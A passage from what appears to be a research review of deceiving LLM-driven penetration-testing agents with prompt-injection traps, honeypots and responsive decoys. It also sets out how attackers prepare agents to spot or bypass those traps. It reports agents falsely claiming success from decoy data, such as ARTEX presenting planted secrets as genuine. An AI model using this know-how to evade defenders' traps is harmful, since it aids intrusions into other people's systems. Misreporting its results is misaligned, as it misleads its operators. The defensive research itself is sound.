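CHeaT's payloads and software are public, so attackers can use them to prepare an agent before sending it into a network, without waiting for models to get better at spotting traps. An informed attacker is one who has done this through a prompt, a filter, training or a policy for choosing targets.

### CHeaT's informed attackers

Ayzenshteyn and colleagues tested eight ways of preparing PentestGPT, running on GPT-4o, for their own traps. They used 2,000 pieces of data, half harmless and half containing a trap. For the test, they had GPT-4o reword each piece. The preparations were of five kinds:

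- **Warnings:** one system prompt described the defence techniques and told the model to avoid them. Another began with PAT, a prefix that other researchers had optimised to resist jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training).
- **Retrieved examples:** each input came with a warning and either similar traps from the training data or relevant passages from the CHeaT paper.
- **Filters:** a classifier screened each input before the agent read it. One classifier looked at word frequencies, and the other was DeBERTa, a small language model trained for the task.
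- **Fine-tuning:** GPT-4o received further training on records of attacks that warned of a trap whenever there was one.
- **Majority vote:** the detectors ran in parallel, and the agent followed the majority.

| Preparation | Defence success rate | Traps rejected | Harmless inputs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.92% | – | – |
| Passages from the paper | 78.14% | 6.47% | 8.83% |
| Similar traps | 74.02% | 10.59% | 8.08% |
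| Word-frequency filter | 70.39% | 16.67% | 5.75% |
| Majority vote | 14.19% | 82.46% | 25.07% |
| Fine-tuning | 10.69% | 81.76% | 49.17% |
| DeBERTa filter | 5.00% | 94.61% | 66.08% |
| Warning about the techniques | 1.04% | 98.67% | 94.12% |
| PAT prefix | 0.35% | 99.65% | 99.02% |

The retrieved examples barely helped, even though the test traps were only reworded versions of traps in the collection. When the agent had passages from the paper, it rejected harmless inputs slightly more often than traps.

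The warning about the techniques cut the defence success rate to about 1 percent, but the agent also rejected 94 percent of harmless inputs. It would have ignored nearly every real password and software flaw it found. The 1 percent rate therefore understates how well the defence worked, because an agent that rejects almost everything has effectively stopped attacking.

The majority vote gave the best balance, but it would be less useful in a network where traps are rare than the test suggested. If 100 of 1,000 items were traps, the vote would reject about 82 of them and 226 of the 900 harmless items, so almost three quarters of its rejections would be mistakes.

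GPT-4o also reacted to the warning more strongly than the other models. With the same warning, Llama 3.1 70B rejected 29 percent of harmless inputs, and the traps still worked 21 percent of the time. The figures were 44 and 15 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 40 and 17 percent for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Ayzenshteyn and colleagues describe the trend as similar across models, but an attacker could do far more with an agent that rejects under a third of harmless inputs than with one that rejects nearly all of them.

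Ready-made protection against prompt injection had similar side effects. Meta's Prompt-Guard filter flagged 29 percent of inputs that contained no injection. When the researchers asked a model to check inputs for injections, it often began attacking the target instead. With HackingBuddy, a protective reminder led to refusals in 88 percent of cases, and markers around the tool output led to refusals in 73 percent.

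A human operator who suspects deception can take over from the agent. To make this harder, CHeaT can use terminal codes to hide payloads from people, as Mantis does.

### Ten traps in a row

Ayzenshteyn and colleagues argue that even the majority vote wouldn't protect an agent for long, because it would meet trap after trap. If each trap has a 14.19 percent chance of working and the traps work independently, the chance that at least one of ten works is

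1 − (1 − 0.1419)¹⁰ = 1 − 0.8581¹⁰ ≈ 0.78

The calculation is correct, but it assumes that the agent's reactions to the traps are independent, which is as doubtful here as in CHeaT's estimate for Llama. In the extreme case, the agent's reaction to the first trap of a given kind determines its reaction to all the others of that kind, so ten traps give the defender only as many chances as there are kinds of trap among them.

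| Kinds of trap among the ten | Chance that at least one works |
|---|---|
| 1 | 14% |
| 2 | 26% |
| 5 | 53% |
| 10 | 78% |

The real figure probably lies between these extremes. All 13 static traps in the AgentSnare comparison failed, which suggests that traps tend to fail together. But dependence can also help the defender, since a false statement in the agent's notes may make the next one more believable. CHeaT tested its informed attackers on one input at a time, so its results don't show which effect is stronger. In either case, a defender gains more from planting different kinds of trap than from adding more of the same kind.

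False alarms accumulate too. If an attack depends on five genuine clues and the majority vote wrongly rejects each with a probability of 25.07 percent, the agent accepts all five only 24 percent of the time, again assuming independence. An attacker can reduce this problem by letting the agent return to rejected clues when it runs out of others, but the agent will then also meet the rejected traps again.

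### Recognising honeypots by their fingerprints

CHeaT's informed attackers had trouble telling traps from ordinary text. Honeypot software is often easier to identify because it imitates a real service imperfectly. A detail that reveals the imitation, such as a login that accepts any password or a reply that never changes, is called a fingerprint. Researchers have published many fingerprints, and honeypot owners are slow to remove them. One internet-wide scan identified 7,605 honeypots with a single packet each and found that 27 percent of the population had gone at least 31 months without an update.

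*Rouxii* (Cordeiro, Mongardini and Vasilomanolakis, 2026) gives an attack agent information about how to recognize honeypots. The model chooses from a fixed set of probes, reads the results and judges whether each service is real, a honeypot or absent. The paper compares two versions of the agent that use the same models, targets and probes and differ only in their prompts. In the informed version, the harness adds a note to each probe result explaining any known fingerprint in it, and the prompt includes a rule for classifying honeypots.

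The researchers used three honeypots: Cowrie, which imitates a remote-login service, Conpot, which imitates industrial controllers, and GasPot, which imitates the fuel gauges at petrol stations. They arranged these in 11 combinations. Some included a real remote-login service or left services out, so an agent couldn't do well by always answering "honeypot". They ran each combination 12 times with each of three downloadable models.

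| Model | Honeypots identified without fingerprint notes | With fingerprint notes |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 14% | 100% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 16% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 26% | 91% |
| All three | 19% (189 of 1,008) | 97% (979 of 1,008) |

Unlike CHeaT's warnings, the notes also reduced false alarms. The uninformed agents mistook the real remote-login service for a honeypot in 7 of 142 cases, and the informed agents did so once.

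The probes revealed signs of a honeypot about equally often in both versions, so the uninformed models had the evidence but didn't interpret it as deception. Cordeiro and colleagues conclude that framing, rather than evidence, limits detection. But the notes also explained what each sign meant, and the prompt supplied a rule for reaching a verdict, which a short script could apply without an LLM. The result is therefore better evidence of how useful a list of fingerprints is than of how well a model reasons about deception.

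Models can recognize some of these fingerprints without notes. Gemma identified Cowrie in all 48 cases this way, once pointing out that the server accepted nonsense usernames. The notes helped most with the less familiar industrial services, raising the identification rate from 11 to 97 percent. The test included no real industrial equipment, so it didn't measure how often an informed agent would mistake a genuine controller for a decoy.

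A false log entry or an unused password has no honeypot software behind it to fingerprint, but it can still look out of place. Tracebit warns that AI attackers can process enough data to notice decoys that don't match their surroundings, such as a credential last used six months ago. Defenders can respond by updating their honeypots and giving each decoy a believable history. Updates also matter because Cordeiro and colleagues found flaws that let an attacker who recognises a honeypot disable it or falsify what it records.

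The study also separated the effect of knowing fingerprints from the effect of a simple warning. After scanning, each agent said what it would do next, first without a warning and then after learning that honeypots were present. The warning led agents to avoid some targets they had planned to attack, including real services. Uninformed agents avoided 23 percent of their planned targets, and informed agents avoided 40 percent.

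### Suspicion as a budget decision

An attacker can abandon a host without being certain that it is a honeypot. In Xie and colleagues' model, the agent has a list of vulnerable hosts, some of which are honeypots, and a fixed budget for running the LLM. After each action, it either continues with the current host or moves on. It aims to break into as many genuine hosts as possible before the money runs out.

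The agent ranks the hosts by two formulas:

rᵢ = bᵢVᵢ − (1 − bᵢ)P

sᵢ = rᵢ − μCᵢ

Here bᵢ is a score from 0 to 1 for how genuine host i looks, and Vᵢ is the severity of its known flaw on the same scale. P is the penalty for entering a honeypot. The result, rᵢ, is the host's value after allowing for suspicion. The second formula subtracts μCᵢ, where Cᵢ is the money already spent on the host and μ represents pressure on the budget.

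The policy works in four steps:

1. Before attacking, a detector sends each host unusual protocol messages and compares the replies with those of known honeypots and real servers. It rejects hosts that look more like honeypots.
2. The agent attacks the remaining host with the highest positive score, sᵢ.
3. Once inside, it runs ordinary commands to see whether the host behaves like a real operating system. It then has the host send data to a collecting server outside. If the host fails either check, the agent leaves.
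4. After each round, the policy raises μ if the agent is spending faster than planned and lowers it if the agent is spending more slowly.

The update in the last step is

μₖ₊₁ = max(μₖ + η(cₖ − λₖ), 0)

where cₖ is the cost of round k, λₖ is the planned cost and η sets how quickly μ adjusts. The starting value of μ was 10, so spending ten cents on a host was enough to cancel even the highest possible score.

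Xie and colleagues tested the policy on eight honeypots and 12 vulnerable machines, using CAI's attack agent with OpenAI's o3-mini. They compared it with choosing hosts at random and with dividing the budget equally. The table shows the average number of genuine hosts confirmed over three runs.

| Budget | Random choice | Equal division | Full policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
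| $2 | 1.33 | 1.00 | 1.33 |
| $3 | 1.66 | 1.66 | 2.33 |
| $4 | 1.66 | 2.33 | 2.66 |
| $5 | 2.33 | 3.00 | 3.66 |

The agent could break into only four of the 12 genuine machines, so the full policy came close to the maximum with a $5 budget. With only three runs per budget, differences of less than one host could easily be due to chance.

Budget pressure, a rule for giving up on expensive targets, contributed more to the gain than either detector, even though it requires no knowledge of honeypots. At $5, the agent still confirmed 3.33 hosts without the first detector, although it spent $0.61 on honeypots instead of $0.18. Without the checks after entry, it confirmed 2.66. Without budget pressure, it confirmed only 0.33 because it kept spending on the same hosts. These results fit the AgentLSD finding that getting out of traps matters more than avoiding them.

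The check after entry made no mistakes on the 16 hosts tested, but the researchers had set up the experiment in its favour. All the honeypots blocked outgoing connections to the collecting server, and all the genuine hosts allowed them. Many organisations block outgoing connections from real servers too, and this attacker would mistake those servers for fakes and abandon them. A defender who could recognise the check's test data could also fool the check by letting that data out of a honeypot and blocking all other outgoing traffic.

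The policy treats a honeypot as a waste of money rather than a source of alarms. Xie and colleagues set P at 0.438, based on how much the agent lost in honeypots under a simpler stopping rule. For a host with a severe flaw (V = 0.9), rᵢ is positive whenever bᵢ is above

P / (V + P) = 0.438 / 1.338 ≈ 0.33

The first detector has already rejected hosts that score below 0.5, so suspicion can move a remaining host down the queue but can't rule it out. At $5, the policy entered honeypots 58 percent of the time, the same rate as random choice. It saved money by leaving quickly, but a monitored honeypot would have raised an alarm by then. If being caught were bad enough to set P at 10, the agent would attack the same host only if it scored above about 0.92, and would have to pass over many genuine hosts.

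### The Tularosa study and its replication

The main evidence on how warnings of deception affect human attackers comes from the Tularosa study, which tested 130 professional red-teamers. *Informing Autonomous Deception Systems with Cyber Expert Performance Data* (2021) explains that the researchers varied whether the network contained decoys and whether they told participants that there might be deception. One of the four resulting groups was warned but faced no decoys. The researchers recorded keystrokes, screens, network traffic and decoy alerts.

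Participants who faced decoys without a warning set off the most decoy alerts. According to *A Descriptive Model for Modelling Attacker Decision-Making in Cyber-Deception* (2025), the increase was statistically significant for scanning, probing and touching decoys. Cordeiro and colleagues, summarizing the study, report that warned participants made less progress and put in more effort, even when they couldn't reliably tell which systems were decoys. A defender who announces deception therefore gets fewer alerts but slows the attack.

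Tracebit repeated the experiment with AI agents in an AWS account and published the results in June 2026. Brucato (2026) reports in *Webinar* that ten leading models made 951 attack runs and took an average of 14 minutes to gain administrator access. In 95.9 percent of the runs that compromised the account, a canary alerted the defender first, a median of eight minutes before the agent's first critical action.

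Tracebit reports that telling the agents they might face deception made the worst outcomes significantly less likely. Brucato describes the reduction in full compromise as dramatic, and hrbrmstr singles out a large drop for Claude Opus 4.7. These accounts don't give the size of the effect.

The replication suggests that agents can respond to a warning much as people do, but perhaps for a different reason. A person may slow down to avoid getting caught, while a model may treat the warning as a hint that its operator wants caution. Tracebit's *AI Agents vs. Canaries* mentions a related difficulty in using AI for research, that models tend to agree with whatever a researcher presents. Warning agents about a different danger, such as unreliable tools, would help show whether the mention of deception matters or whether any warning makes them more cautious.

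The finding also seems to conflict with *Honeyquest for LLMs*, where models attacked most of the traps they had recognised. According to hrbrmstr, its researchers acknowledge the conflict and say it could come from differences in the environment, the prompts or the kinds of deception. One likely factor is that a live agent can give up or run out of time, which can't happen in a questionnaire.

### Trust and paralysis

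Ayzenshteyn and colleagues argue that no level of suspicion is safe for an attack agent, because total scepticism paralyses it and trust exposes it to traps. This holds if the agent can only become more or less suspicious of everything. But an agent that gets better at telling traps from genuine items can become both less hesitant and harder to trap, as Rouxii did.

The difference shows in how much an agent learns when it flags something as a trap. Suppose it starts out thinking that an item is equally likely to be a trap or genuine. After a flag, the probability of a trap is

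p = T / (T + F)

where T is the share of traps that it flags and F is the share of genuine items that it flags.

| Informed attacker | T | F | Probability of a trap after a flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with CHeaT's warning | 98.67% | 94.12% | 51% |
| CHeaT's majority vote | 82.46% | 25.07% | 77% |
| Rouxii with fingerprint notes, remote login only | 97.9% | 0.7% | 99% |

The tests used different material, so the table doesn't rank the methods. It does show that the warning paralysed GPT-4o because the agent acted on the flags as if they were reliable, though they contained almost no information. The fingerprint notes gave Rouxii a good reason to avoid particular services and trust the rest.

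Knowledge of deception therefore helps the attacker when it identifies particular decoys, or when the agent can check a lead with little effort and leave. It helps the defender when it makes real targets look suspicious and the agent can't test them without risking an alarm. An attacker who finds that general warnings make an agent too cautious can replace them in the prompt with a list of known decoys' fingerprints, but the agent will remain exposed to any decoy that isn't on the list.

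Defenders can't add a warning to the attacker's prompt, as Tracebit notes, but they can put one where the agent will read it. Tracebit did this in October by planting a fake penetration-testing report, which worked on four models but not on GPT-6 Astra. This defense relies on the intruder believing the report.

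## Decoys that respond to what the agent does

Eleven of the 13 static traps in the AgentSnare comparison failed because they didn't fit the agent's theory or because the agent disproved them with a command or two. A responsive decoy can avoid both problems because it generates new content based on what the agent has done. If the agent is looking for passwords, the decoy can show it a file that contains one. If the agent tries the password, the decoy can let it log in, so a check that would have led it to abandon a static trap gives it a reason to stay.

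Each check also risks exposing the decoy. Suppose each answer has a 90 percent chance of being believable and the agent leaves after the first bad one. The decoy then survives ten checks only 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35 percent of the time. At 99 percent per answer, it survives ten checks 90 percent of the time but a hundred checks only 37 percent. These figures are pessimistic because real agents often overlook mistakes, but a decoy meant to absorb a hundred commands still has to be very consistent.

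### Why an LLM alone makes a poor decoy

The simplest responsive decoy is an LLM that imitates a server. Bridges, Mitchell and colleagues (2025) reviewed such honeypots in *SoK* and concluded that AI agents are the right targets for them. Most bots that attack public honeypots are too simple to justify the cost of an LLM, while skilled human attackers recognize the imitation.

In *Honeyval*, Vero, Kaczmarczyck and colleagues (2026) used LLMs to imitate 16 web applications. A model read each application's specification and wrote the replies to an attack agent's requests. The agents sent these decoys 78.5 requests on average, compared with 30.7 for simple rule-based ones. The agents knew they might meet a honeypot, and they flagged the LLM decoys in 24 percent of runs. When they did, they commonly cited contradictions between replies, and sometimes slow replies. Even the fastest decoy models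 took more than three seconds to answer.

In one variation, a second model decided whether each request depended on the earlier conversation, and the honeypot ignored that conversation when a request didn't. With Gemini 3 Flash running the honeypot, the rate at which the attacker, Gemini CLI, detected it rose from 38 to 66 percent. Gemini CLI also mistook many real applications for honeypots, so the increase is more informative than the rates themselves.

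Prompt injection made the decoys worse. When Vero and colleagues told the honeypots to try injections on visitors that seemed to be AI agents, the average visit shortened to 49.1 requests and the detection rate rose to 50 percent. Telling the honeypots to convince attackers that the application was secure, an idea from CHeaT, lengthened the average visit to 101.9 requests but raised the detection rate to 45 percent.

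Cantelli-Forti, Marasco and colleagues (2026), in *Make the Adversary Spend More*, argue that a decoy should store its facts outside the model and use the model only to put them into words. Their first prototype, a cloud model prompted to act as a Linux command line, confused files with directories and printed its reasoning. In a later version, the Cowrie honeypot maintains the file system and handles the commands it supports, and a local model handles the rest.

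This division leaves the model with the hardest commands. One model, Gemma 4 26B-A4B, passed about 97 percent of automatic plausibility checks on its own but only 57 percent inside the honeypot, where it often wrote lines such as "The user wants to...". Filters and fixed replies raised its pass rate to about 100 percent on a set of 13 commands. Cantelli-Forti and colleagues have measured what this honeypot costs the defender, but not yet how attackers respond to it.

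### How AgentSnare builds its decoy

AgentSnare attaches a simulated computer to a real web application. A proxy in front of the application adds hints about a maintenance service that allows remote login without a password. The hints appear in places that intruders routinely check, such as HTML comments, response headers and robots.txt, a file that lists pages search engines should skip. The application works as before and keeps its flaws, so an agent that ignores the hints can still break in.

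The hints are static traps, and the decoy becomes responsive only after the agent logs in. It then has four parts:

- **The ledger** holds every fact that the decoy has established, such as files, accounts and any changes the agent has made.
- **The graph of next discoveries** links each object to steps that could plausibly follow, for example a password to the service it opens. For each command, the graph limits what the decoy may reveal.
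- **The constructor**, a small language model with 4 billion parameters, proposes new content.
- **The virtual kernel**, an ordinary program, checks each proposal and runs the simulated computer.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues write the constructor's job at step t as

(õₜ, ΔWₜ) = M(hₜ, aₜ, Wₜ, Fₜ, q)

The model M receives the visit history hₜ, the agent's latest command aₜ, the ledger Wₜ, the permitted discoveries Fₜ and the application profile q. It returns a proposed reply õₜ and a list of new facts ΔWₜ that must hold for the reply to be true.

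Suppose the agent asks to read /src/app/.env, a file in which developers often keep settings and passwords.

1. The kernel looks for the file in the ledger. If the decoy hasn't created it yet, the kernel calls the constructor.
2. The graph allows the file to reveal settings and credentials, but not an unrelated way to gain administrator rights.
3. The constructor proposes text for the file, which might include the address of an internal database and the login details of a deployment account. It also lists the file, the database host and the credentials as new facts.
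4. The kernel checks that the reply suits the command, agrees with the ledger and stays within the graph's limits. It also checks that the reply contains no real secrets and doesn't break basic rules, such as file permissions.
5. If the proposal fails, the agent gets an error that adds no new facts. If it passes, the kernel saves the facts, adds the new leads to the graph and shows the text.

When the agent rereads the file, the kernel returns the same text without calling the model. If the agent edits the file, the edit stays. If it looks for the database, it finds what the file led it to expect, because the host is already in the ledger. A false claim about a database with nothing else to support it would fail this check.

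### Training the constructor on simulated attackers

A reply can be believable without keeping an attacker engaged. Wang, Zhao and colleagues had the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash play both sides of thousands of exchanges to teach the constructor which replies keep an attacker engaged. The two sides had separate prompts and histories, so neither could see the other's reasoning.

At each step, the simulated attacker gave a command and the simulated defender wrote three possible replies. The kernel discarded any that failed its checks. For each remaining reply, the researchers sampled four possible next moves by the attacker, then chose the reply that most often led the attacker to continue exploring the decoy. If replies tied, they favoured those that led the attacker to explore the new content, then those that raised less suspicion. The exchange then continued from the chosen reply.

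This produced 24,807 chosen replies from 503 simulated attacks, which the researchers used to train Qwen3-4B, a small downloadable model. None of the training data came from CVE-Bench, the source of the test applications, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash wasn't one of the attackers in the main test, so success there can't come from memorising the applications or DeepSeek-V4-Flash's habits. But each reply was chosen by looking only one move ahead, so the training didn't directly reward replies that would keep an attacker busy twenty moves later.

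### What AgentSnare achieved

Wang, Zhao and colleagues measure a decoy's influence in three ways:

- **Delay** is the share of all the agent's tool calls that go to the decoy.
- **Divert** is the share of calls that go to the decoy after the agent first enters it.
- **Defuse** is the share of the agent's claims to have completed the task that rest on evidence from the decoy.

If an agent enters the decoy on its 40th call and sends 80 of its remaining 160 calls there, Divert is 50 percent. Delay is 81 out of 200 calls, or about 40 percent.

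The test used the same 15 applications, four models and limits as the static-trap comparison, with three attempts at each of the 60 model-application pairs. The researchers also tested two other decoys behind the same proxy. Cowrie has a fixed file system and scripted replies, and HoneyLLMd uses GPT-5.4-mini to adapt its replies.

| Defence | Delay | Divert | Defuse | Pairs exploited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
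| None | – | – | – | 29 of 60 |
| Cowrie | 15.6% | 19.9% | 28.9% | 19 of 60 |
| HoneyLLMd | 28.4% | 34.3% | 71.4% | 13 of 60 |
| AgentSnare | 49.9% | 57.2% | 89.5% | 0 of 60 |

With no defence in place, the strongest attacker, Claude Opus 4.6, exploited 13 of the 15 applications. It exploited nine with Cowrie, seven with HoneyLLMd and none with AgentSnare. The real flaws stayed open throughout, so the agents failed because of their own choices, not because anything blocked them.

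None of the 60 pairs succeeded with AgentSnare, but that overstates the certainty because 31 of them had also failed without any defence. If the other 29 were independent, the true success rate for such pairs could still be as high as about 12 percent, and they aren't fully independent because they involve the same 15 applications.

It is also unclear why the protection was complete when an agent with 200 calls still had about 100 left for the real application and its own local work. Perhaps 100 calls weren't enough, in which case an attacker could recover by doubling the budget. Running undefended agents with a limit of 100 calls would test this. Alternatively, evidence from the decoy may have misled the agents about the real application too. Of the 724 claims of success the agents made in 180 runs, 648 were based on the decoy. Outside a benchmark, where no automatic grader rejects false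 claims, an operator might accept one and end the attack.

A further experiment tested the system with parts removed, using MiniMax-M3.1-Flash as the attacker. In two versions, the commercial model GPT-6 Luna replaced the constructor.

| Version of the decoy | Applications exploited |
|---|---|
| No defence | 6 of 15 |
| GPT-6 Luna alone, replying turn by turn | 4 of 15 |
| Qwen3-4B without the training, with the kernel | 3 of 15 |
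| GPT-6 Luna with the kernel | 1 of 15 |
| AgentSnare | 0 of 15 |

The order supports storing facts outside the model, because adding the ledger and kernel to GPT-6 Luna cut the number of exploited applications from four to one. It also suggests that the training helped. But with only 15 applications, differences of three could be due to chance. GPT-6 Luna alone had a Delay only 5.8 percentage points lower than AgentSnare's, yet agents still exploited four applications, so the share of calls that a decoy absorbs is a poor measure of how well it protects the real target.

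### A suspicious attacker

Wang, Zhao and colleagues also tested AgentSnare against Rouxii, the agent that looks for signs of honeypots, running on GPT-5.4. Rouxii exploited three of the 15 applications when they had no defence, one with HoneyLLMd and none with AgentSnare. Rouxii sent 39.6 percent of its calls to AgentSnare, slightly more than the 37.7 percent GPT-5.4 sent in the main test. A smaller share of its claims rested on the decoy, 77.6 percent compared with 96.5 percent.

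Suspicion seems to have made the agent more careful about what it reported, but not about where it spent its time. But the two runs used different harnesses, which may explain some of the difference. There were also only three successes to prevent, so the test is weak evidence of how well AgentSnare protects an application from an informed attacker.

The fingerprints that Cordeiro and colleagues gave Rouxii describe Cowrie, Conpot and GasPot. AgentSnare was new and had no published fingerprints, so this tested it only against general suspicion. If AgentSnare became popular, attackers could study it and write fingerprints for it too. Those would have to use something other than slow replies, because its median response time was about 0.16 seconds even with 32 attackers connected at once.

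### AgentTrap and the limits of a single decoy page

A responsive decoy doesn't always keep agents away from a real flaw. In *AgentTrap*, Wang, Yu and Sun (2026) placed a decoy address in a web application next to a real one that had an SQL injection flaw. Ordinary users had no reason to visit the decoy, but an agent exploring the application could find it.

An LLM writes the decoy's replies, using the agent's earlier requests and the real application's current state. The first replies reveal little, but they show stronger signs of a flaw if the agent keeps probing with more targeted requests. Eventually the decoy replies that privileged access requires an API key, a secret that lets a program use an online service. This is meant to get the agent to send its own key, which the defender records.

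This doesn't require prompt injection. An agent that ignored every instruction in its data could still send the key because it believed the key would let it in, just as agents in *Say Shibboleth* filled in the required name field.

Wang, Yu and Sun tested eight publicly available attack agents, each with two models and three runs per model. The agents exploited the real flaw in 46 of 48 runs without a defence (95.8 percent) and in 38 of 48 with AgentTrap (79.2 percent). They succeeded in 44 runs against a fixed fake reply and in 43 against a version that asked for the key after exactly three interactions. AgentTrap captured a key in nine runs (18.8 percent).

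Most of the effect came from two harnesses, CAI and PentestAgent. Their successes fell from 11 of 12 runs to 5 of 12, while those of the other six harnesses fell from 35 of 36 to 33 of 36. All nine captured keys came from CAI and PentestAgent. With the DeepSeek-V4-Flash model, both agents gave up their key in every run and never exploited the real flaw. CAI gave up its key even though its prompt tells the model to check replies for malicious content; the request looked like an ordinary part of an exploit.

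The other agents' keys were safe for two reasons. AIDA, Claude Code and PentestGPT ran on Claude models, which recognised an attempt to steal credentials and refused. Strix ran on the same DeepSeek models as CAI, but its tools work in a sandbox that can't reach the key, so the key would have been safe even if the model had tried to comply. An attacker can therefore defeat this trap with a model that is better at recognising such attempts or with a harness that keeps secrets out of the model's reach. The harness is cheaper and doesn't depend on the model recognising each new trick.

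These protections explain why the key theft failed, but not why the agents went on to exploit the real flaw. A simpler explanation is that the flaw was easy, since the agents nearly always found it when there was no defence. AgentTrap also offered one suspicious address, whereas AgentSnare offered a whole computer to explore. AgentSnare's applications were harder too. Even without a defence and with three attempts at each pair, its agents exploited only about half of the pairs. The two results therefore don't show which system would do better on the same target.

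### Sending the attacker to a copy

AgentSnare and AgentTrap both leave the real flaw within reach and rely on the agent to prefer the decoy. *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* describes a system that removes that choice. Once the system identifies a visitor as an attacker, it sends all of that visitor's later requests to an isolated copy of the application, called the shadow.

Before any attack, one LLM agent reads the application's source code and lists up to ten places an attacker is likely to target. A second agent uses the list to plan fake pages, hints and honeytokens. Automatic checks make sure, among other things, that no fake page replaces a real one.

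During an attack, a router (an ordinary program that decides where each request goes) classifies the visitor as normal, suspect or confirmed. A visitor becomes suspect if it sends text that resembles an attack or makes a burst of requests for missing pages. It becomes confirmed if it uses a honeytoken, opens a fake page or sends an attack to one of the predicted places. The router sends the confirming request and all the visitor's later requests to the shadow instead of the original.

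The shadow runs the same software as the original, so it gives consistent answers without an LLM having to invent them. An agent can exploit the flaw in the shadow too, but it gets only a fake secret.

The study compared three arms. Arm A had no defence. Arm B had the planned decoys and the router. Arm C added an LLM that could place new decoys on the shadow up to three times per attack. It also added extra rules for confirming attackers and a guard that stopped the real secret from leaving. The attackers were Claude Opus 4.8 and ARTEX running on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Opus 4.8 attacked 40 applications, and ARTEX attacked the same 40 plus 20 new ones, each once per arm. Both were instructed to be sceptical of convenient shortcuts but were not told that a honeypot was present.

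| Attacker and applications | Arm A | Arm B | Arm C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, 40 from CVE-Bench | 26 compromised | 5 | 1 |
| ARTEX, the same 40 | 20 compromised | 0 | 0 |
| ARTEX, 20 new ones | 15 compromised | 0 | 0 |

The last row is the fairest test because the researchers had developed the defence using Opus 4.8 and the first 40 applications. The second row is weaker evidence than it looks because only 31 of the arm B runs were valid. Most of the others broke the rules by using a web tool. None of the invalid runs that the researchers recorded compromised the original either.

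ARTEX's exploits often still worked, but the defence had moved them to the shadow, where they did no harm. In arm B, ARTEX broke into the shadow on 14 of the 40 applications and 12 of the 20 new ones.

### How much came from deception

Much of this protection comes from routing. After confirmation, what the agent believes no longer affects the original application, because an agent that worked out where it was would still be on the shadow unless it could return as a different visitor.

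Before the router confirms an agent, deception could help by drawing the agent into a decoy. In 28 of the 51 valid arm B runs with ARTEX, the router confirmed the agent because the agent sent an attack to a predicted location. This is ordinary detection, although an LLM had chosen where to look. Fake pages and other decoys triggered confirmation in the remaining 23 runs. The router would probably have confirmed some of those agents later without the decoys, but perhaps only after they reached the real flaw. The LLM had failed to predict the flaw's location in 17 of its 39 plans for CVE-Bench, so the decoys gave the router a useful second chance to detect the agent.

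*A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* acknowledges that its results can't show that moving an attacker is better than blocking one, because the study had no arm in which the router blocked confirmed attackers. An error message would have protected the original from a confirmed attacker just as well. The argument for the shadow, which nobody has tested, is that an attacker who receives errors knows to try another address, while one whose exploit has worked may think the job is done.

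Deception also affected what ARTEX reported. In 30 of its 110 valid runs in arms B and C, it presented a planted secret as genuine, and in 20 of those it had no working exploit. In one run, it tried a leaked administrator password and called it a decoy when it didn't work, but then reported that a planted key from the same file was real. Opus 4.8 never submitted a planted secret in 80 runs.

The LLM that added decoys during an attack made no clear difference. Compromises by Opus 4.8 fell from five to one between arms B and C, and ARTEX's reports of planted secrets rose from 10 to 17 in the 51 comparable pairs of runs. Both changes could be due to chance. Since the LLM started only after the attacker reached the shadow, the extra rules probably explain any reduction in compromises. A defender who can identify attackers early and run a copy of the application may therefore gain little from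 generating new content. AgentSnare's approach is more useful when the defender can't confidently identify an attacker, because it doesn't need to move anyone to a copy.

If the router misclassified a customer as an attacker, it would trap that customer on the copy. In 117 runs, it never misclassified a program that imitated an ordinary visitor, but that program only followed links. Real customers also log in, search and upload files, which can look more like an attack.

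### What the experiments leave out

In all three studies, the researchers ran the attacking agents themselves against software in containers. AgentTrap used one application with one flaw. AgentSnare used 15 applications and *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* used 60, but each application was a single web service, not a company network with years of accumulated files. No one reviewed the agents' findings, whereas people did in the GTG-1002 campaign. A person who saw an agent repeatedly report the same internal database might send it back to the original target.

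An agent can also test whether it can send data to an outside server, which consistent text can't fake. The check that Xie and colleagues run after entry has two parts. The first looks for contradictions and files that don't persist, and AgentSnare should pass it because of its ledger. The second requires sending data to an outside server. AgentSnare's simulated computer would presumably fail that part unless the defender gave it a real outgoing connection, which carries risks.

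Routing is most vulnerable to attackers who change address. In the Gingerbread experiments, each attacker had its own connection point, so the router never had to tell visitors apart. On the open internet, an attacker could perfect an exploit on the shadow and then send it from a new address. The router would still send this first request to the shadow if it targeted one of the predicted places, but if the plan had missed the flaw, an exploit that took only one request would probably reach the original.

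Recognising returning attackers would reduce this risk. Cantelli-Forti and colleagues propose scoring how well each new visit matches earlier ones:

Γ(r, Sᵢ) = Σₖ βₖ φₖ(r, Sᵢ)

Here r is the new visit and Sᵢ is the stored record of attacker i. Each φₖ measures how well one clue matches, from 0 to 1, and βₖ is that clue's weight. Reusing a planted password or a back door from an earlier visit counts for more than sharing a network address, since it ties the visitor to something an earlier attacker did. If one record has a high score and a clear lead, the visitor returns to the same decoy in the state it was left in. Otherwise, until more evidence arrives, the visitor sees only details that don't conflict with any of the likely records.

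This could also help with a team of agents. If ARTEX's workers connected from different addresses and each found a different version of the same file, their shared notes would expose the contradiction. Cantelli-Forti and colleagues have specified the scoring system but haven't yet connected it to their honeypot. An attacker who returns from a new address with only a finished exploit would also give the system few clues to match, which limits its use for routing.

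## What deception adds to hardening and detection

Most of the experiments with decoys left the real flaw open to see whether the agent would still find it. A defender who knows about a flaw would normally fix it, which is a form of hardening. Deception is worth adding only if it does something that hardening can't. In *Optional Traps*, the independent researcher Raditio Ghifiardi tested whether it does by comparing a hardened system with an equally hardened one that also contained a trap.

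His target was a mock online service that let clients export its synthetic records only with a secret key. Its deliberate flaw was a debug page, the kind developers use to diagnose problems, that showed the real key to anyone who opened it.

### Decoys beside the path

Ghifiardi first left the leak open and put decoys elsewhere on the server. One version had a backup file containing a honeytoken key and an old internal interface. In another, the old interface returned an endless series of pages. The attacking agent ran on a small local model with 9.7 billion parameters and was limited to 25 requests and three minutes.

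In both versions, the agent read the real key and exported the records in six requests without opening any decoys. Each version had only one session, and both sessions used the same random seed and number of tokens, so they were probably the same run twice. In a third session, with no decoys, the agent found the key but kept sending its export request to the wrong address until time ran out, so small models can fail for reasons unrelated to the defence.

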